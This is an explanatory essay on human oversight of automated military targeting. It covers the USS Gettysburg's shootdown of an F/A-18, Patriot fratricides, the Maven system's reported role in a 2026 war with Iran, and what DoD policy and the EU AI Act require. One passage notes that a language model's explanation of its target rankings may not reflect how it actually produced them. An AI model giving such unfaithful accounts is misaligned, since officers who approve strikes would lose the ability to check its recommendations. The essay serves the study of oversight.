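In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the ship's system had labelled both aircraft "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the ship's crew wrongly believed their identification friend or foe (IFF) system and their data link with other units were working.

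The IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, but the people on watch did not know it was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships. The equipment was only part of the explanation, because the Navy's investigation also judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given the information he had.

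On such a ship, a trace that listed "no friendly reply" would be accurate but misleading. A more useful line would be "IFF not working since 21:00". Designers could add such a status beside any condition that depends on a sensor, provided the system can detect the sensor's failure. The Tornado's cockpit couldn't detect its own IFF failure. After that accident, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended a warning for every type of IFF failure.

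### Maven and the approval button

Targeting aids now do more than classify tracks. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir and running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The commentary divides 24 hours by a widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes a day and gets about 86 seconds per decision.

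That average rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each target, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. But difficult targets need more time than the average, and a commander who receives a short list of targets may never see what the system left out. To find out how much oversight there was, an investigator would need to know who reviewed each target, for how long and with what evidence.

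In September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. The F/A-18 shootdown supports her point. Commanders had added a human step before launch, but on Hawley's account the officer who took that step did not realise it would fire a missile.

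Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that systems based on statistical inference fail differently from traditional software. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, and investigators may find it hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A rule-based system's output can also change abruptly. In the convoy example, 50 mm of rain leaves the ford open and 51 mm closes it. But anyone reading that trace can find the threshold, whereas a statistical model may have no single line that explains the change.

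Some of the evidence on rule-based systems still applies to Maven and similar aids. An outdated record can mislead any of these systems, two sources can share an error, and an operator needs time and an independent source to find the mistake. People still set some of the rules. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, said at the hearing that if commanders decide what level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit. Mysyshyn added that AI would not correct a false assumption about who is a lawful target. Officers can examine such limits and assumptions as they would any written rule.

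The guarantee of faithfulness does not extend to language models, because a model's explanation of why it ranked one building above another may not match how it produced the ranking. An officer should therefore check the claims in that explanation against imagery and other intelligence.

### What the law asks of operators

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, according to Military Times. It also calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The directive covers weapon systems, but the witnesses at the hearing were also concerned about software that influences a decision before anyone uses a weapon.

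Much depends on how the military applies the word "appropriate". Patriot operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley writes that this requirement had little effect on development or operations, and that people claimed to meet it by having "a warm body" at the control station. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

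Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific about what overseers must be able to do. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A trace could help overseers interpret the output, but it would reveal little about the system's general limitations, which the Patriot crews most needed to know. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

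The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a system such as Patriot. Civilian operators will have to wait for Article 14 to apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

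### A trace during a decision and in an inquiry

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while the investigators had months. A trace used during a decision has to be short and point the operator to something they can check at once. An inquiry can use a much longer record, including the raw sensor data, the software version, the state of the equipment, what appeared on each screen and who pressed what.

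A line of a reasoning trace that is useless to operators at the time can still be valuable to investigators. The speed and altitude limits that Patriot applied would have meant little to a crew who believed they were under attack. The RAF's investigators identified the breadth of the criteria as a contributory factor and could say how the criteria should change. Such a finding can protect other aircraft, though it comes too late for the one involved in the accident.

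Investigators can also use records to correct people's accounts. Crowe first told the public that the Iranian aircraft was at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving, and outside the normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was at 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. With only the crew's testimony, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft had been descending.

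Investigators can rerun a rule-based system's rules on the stored facts, change one fact and see whether the conclusion changes. They can do something similar with a statistical system if someone has saved the exact model, inputs and settings. Rerunning the model can show which inputs affected the result, but it doesn't recover a chain of reasons that the system never recorded. A War on the Rocks commentary cites the 2021 review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The commentary warns that nobody could learn from a mistake in this way if an AI system had chosen the target by a process that no one could follow.

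On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside a naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. US investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but Military Times reports that the Pentagon has not released their findings. Members of Congress have asked whether Maven identified the school as a target. To answer that question, investigators would need records of which system or person proposed the building, how old the information about it was, and what the approving officer saw.

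Investigators can also misuse a detailed record. An inquiry after the F/A-18 shootdown recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because evidence that is obvious to a board with months to study it may not be obvious to an officer with seconds to act. If a trace had been on the screen, a board might conclude that the operator had fair warning, even though a display log doesn't show what the operator read or understood.

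Feldstein urged the Pentagon to review whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly across thousands of strikes, instead of waiting for individual disasters. Such a review would show how often people had approved wrong targets. If reviewers also determined which of the recommendations officers had rejected were wrong, the Pentagon could calculate the share of wrong recommendations that officers caught, which the Patriot inquiries could not provide.
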